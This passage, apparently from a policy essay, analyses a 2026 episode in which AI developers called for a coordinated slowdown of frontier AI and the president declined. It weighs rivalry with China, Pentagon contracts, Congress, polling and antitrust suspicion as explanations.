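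Anthropic kept its one firm promise and began working with embedded evaluators. In November, Amodei said that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He said Anthropic had taken first steps toward following these rules voluntarily.

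### Congress, the polls and the midterm elections

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar asked Congress for much more than the executives had. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning signs, and pause advanced AI development. It hasn't become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress. That ban is fairly close to the speed limit in Amodei's November proposal, though Casar wants to stop superintelligence and Amodei wants to build it carefully.

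Public opinion was closer to the executives' view than to Trump's. In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. The poll didn't measure how many would still want a slowdown if it meant losing the country's lead over China, which is how Trump and Johnson described the choice.

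Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few races other than some local ones, but that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favoring safety did well. It also described strong AI legislation as much more likely than before, though a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Members of Congress who want a slowdown will therefore need Republican support, and Republicans like Johnson will ask about China.

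### Which mechanisms the episode shows

Rivalry with China was the most visible obstacle to a slowdown. Trump and Johnson both gave it as a reason, Sacks also raised it, and Amodei built his plan around it. None of this shows that the Pentagon's contracts caused the refusal. Concern about China had shaped American policy before the CDAO signed any prototype agreement, and Johnson would have known about the rivalry without a briefing from OpenAI.

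Pentagon money did not keep executives quiet. Musk was the first to agree with Amodei, although his company SpaceX earns far more from the government than the other developers do. The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke up while their companies were moving onto classified networks. Anthropic's case is weaker evidence because it had already lost its Pentagon business. Posting a supportive message also required almost no sacrifice. We would know much more about the contracts' influence if one of these companies had canceled a training run that the Pentagon was waiting for.

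The episode also provides almost no evidence about whether the Pentagon would replace a developer that held back, because no developer visibly did. The companies did say that none of them could risk slowing down alone, but they had plenty of commercial reasons for that.

The episode also shows little about reliance on new models. The military was planning around a steady supply of better models, but Trump, Johnson and Sacks didn't argue that soldiers needed them. The phrase "unilateral disarmament" comes closest to that argument, but people worry about disarmament because of what an enemy might do, so the phrase is better evidence of rivalry than of reliance.

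A public resignation, an incident that outside investigators had written about, and the companies' own accounts of faster progress were enough to prompt the call for a slowdown despite the secrecy. Secrecy might have affected Trump's response, because nobody outside the government knows what his officials told him in private. It is also impossible to tell, for the same reason, whether officials with a stake in military AI pushed him to refuse. If the new Congress takes up a slowdown bill, defense officials may have to testify about what they would lose under it, and their testimony would be much better evidence than anything from September.

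There was also no sign that defense ties helped the case for a pause. The security agencies were supposed to be testing frontier models by then, and the results could in theory have alarmed the president. Either the tests found nothing alarming, or the results didn't reach him, or they didn't persuade him. The public record doesn't show which of these happened, but it doesn't support the idea that officials become more cautious as they see more of the technology.

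In June, the government had shown that it could take a model offline within days. In September, the developers wanted its help to slow down, and it declined. The episode supports one part of the case for state power, that the developers needed the government for a coordinated slowdown, but it also shows that this power helps little when the president doesn't want one. No military leader is known to have vouched for a slowdown as the Joint Chiefs vouched for the test ban in 1963. The episode leaves open whether a single national project would be easier to stop, since there wasn't one, and whether government help in guarding models against theft would make a pause last longer.

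### Other explanations for the refusal

Trump might well have rejected the call for a slowdown even if the Pentagon had never bought a frontier model. AI is a large part of his economic policy, and he kept backing data centers while politicians in both parties were distancing themselves from them. Basu reports that he increasingly treats American AI dominance as central to his legacy.

The administration also has ideological reasons to oppose a pause. It generally prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, and Trump had dismissed the danger before he heard the proposal. If he believes the danger is a hoax, he has no need to weigh it against the threat from China. In the invented example of a government weighing a pause, he would put the reduction in the chance of disaster at about zero, so even a tiny military disadvantage would rule out a pause.

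Amodei's fight with the Pentagon was probably a minor factor in the response to his warning. It had already made him less popular with Trump's supporters, which could have made the warning easier to dismiss. But Trump didn't make an exception for Altman or Musk, who had no such fight, and he invited Amodei to sign the accord about two weeks later.

Distrust of the companies went well beyond the administration. In October, the Washington Monthly published *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), which called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and set out how to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Hanley and Rao are no allies of Sacks, but they shared his suspicion that the biggest companies wanted protection more than safety. The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement among the leading companies to go slower could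 also keep prices up and save them billions in computing costs, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could exceed $2 trillion.

Amodei would reply that a company acting alone loses customers to its rivals without making the world much safer. That is a good reason to want an agreement, but the companies could have reduced the distrust by doing more on their own. For example, a developer could have published a limit on its rate of progress, promised to keep to it if the others did the same, and let its embedded evaluators check. Its lawyers would have had to review the wording, but the company would have given up very little until its rivals joined. By December, the public still had no clear measure of how much any developer had slowed.
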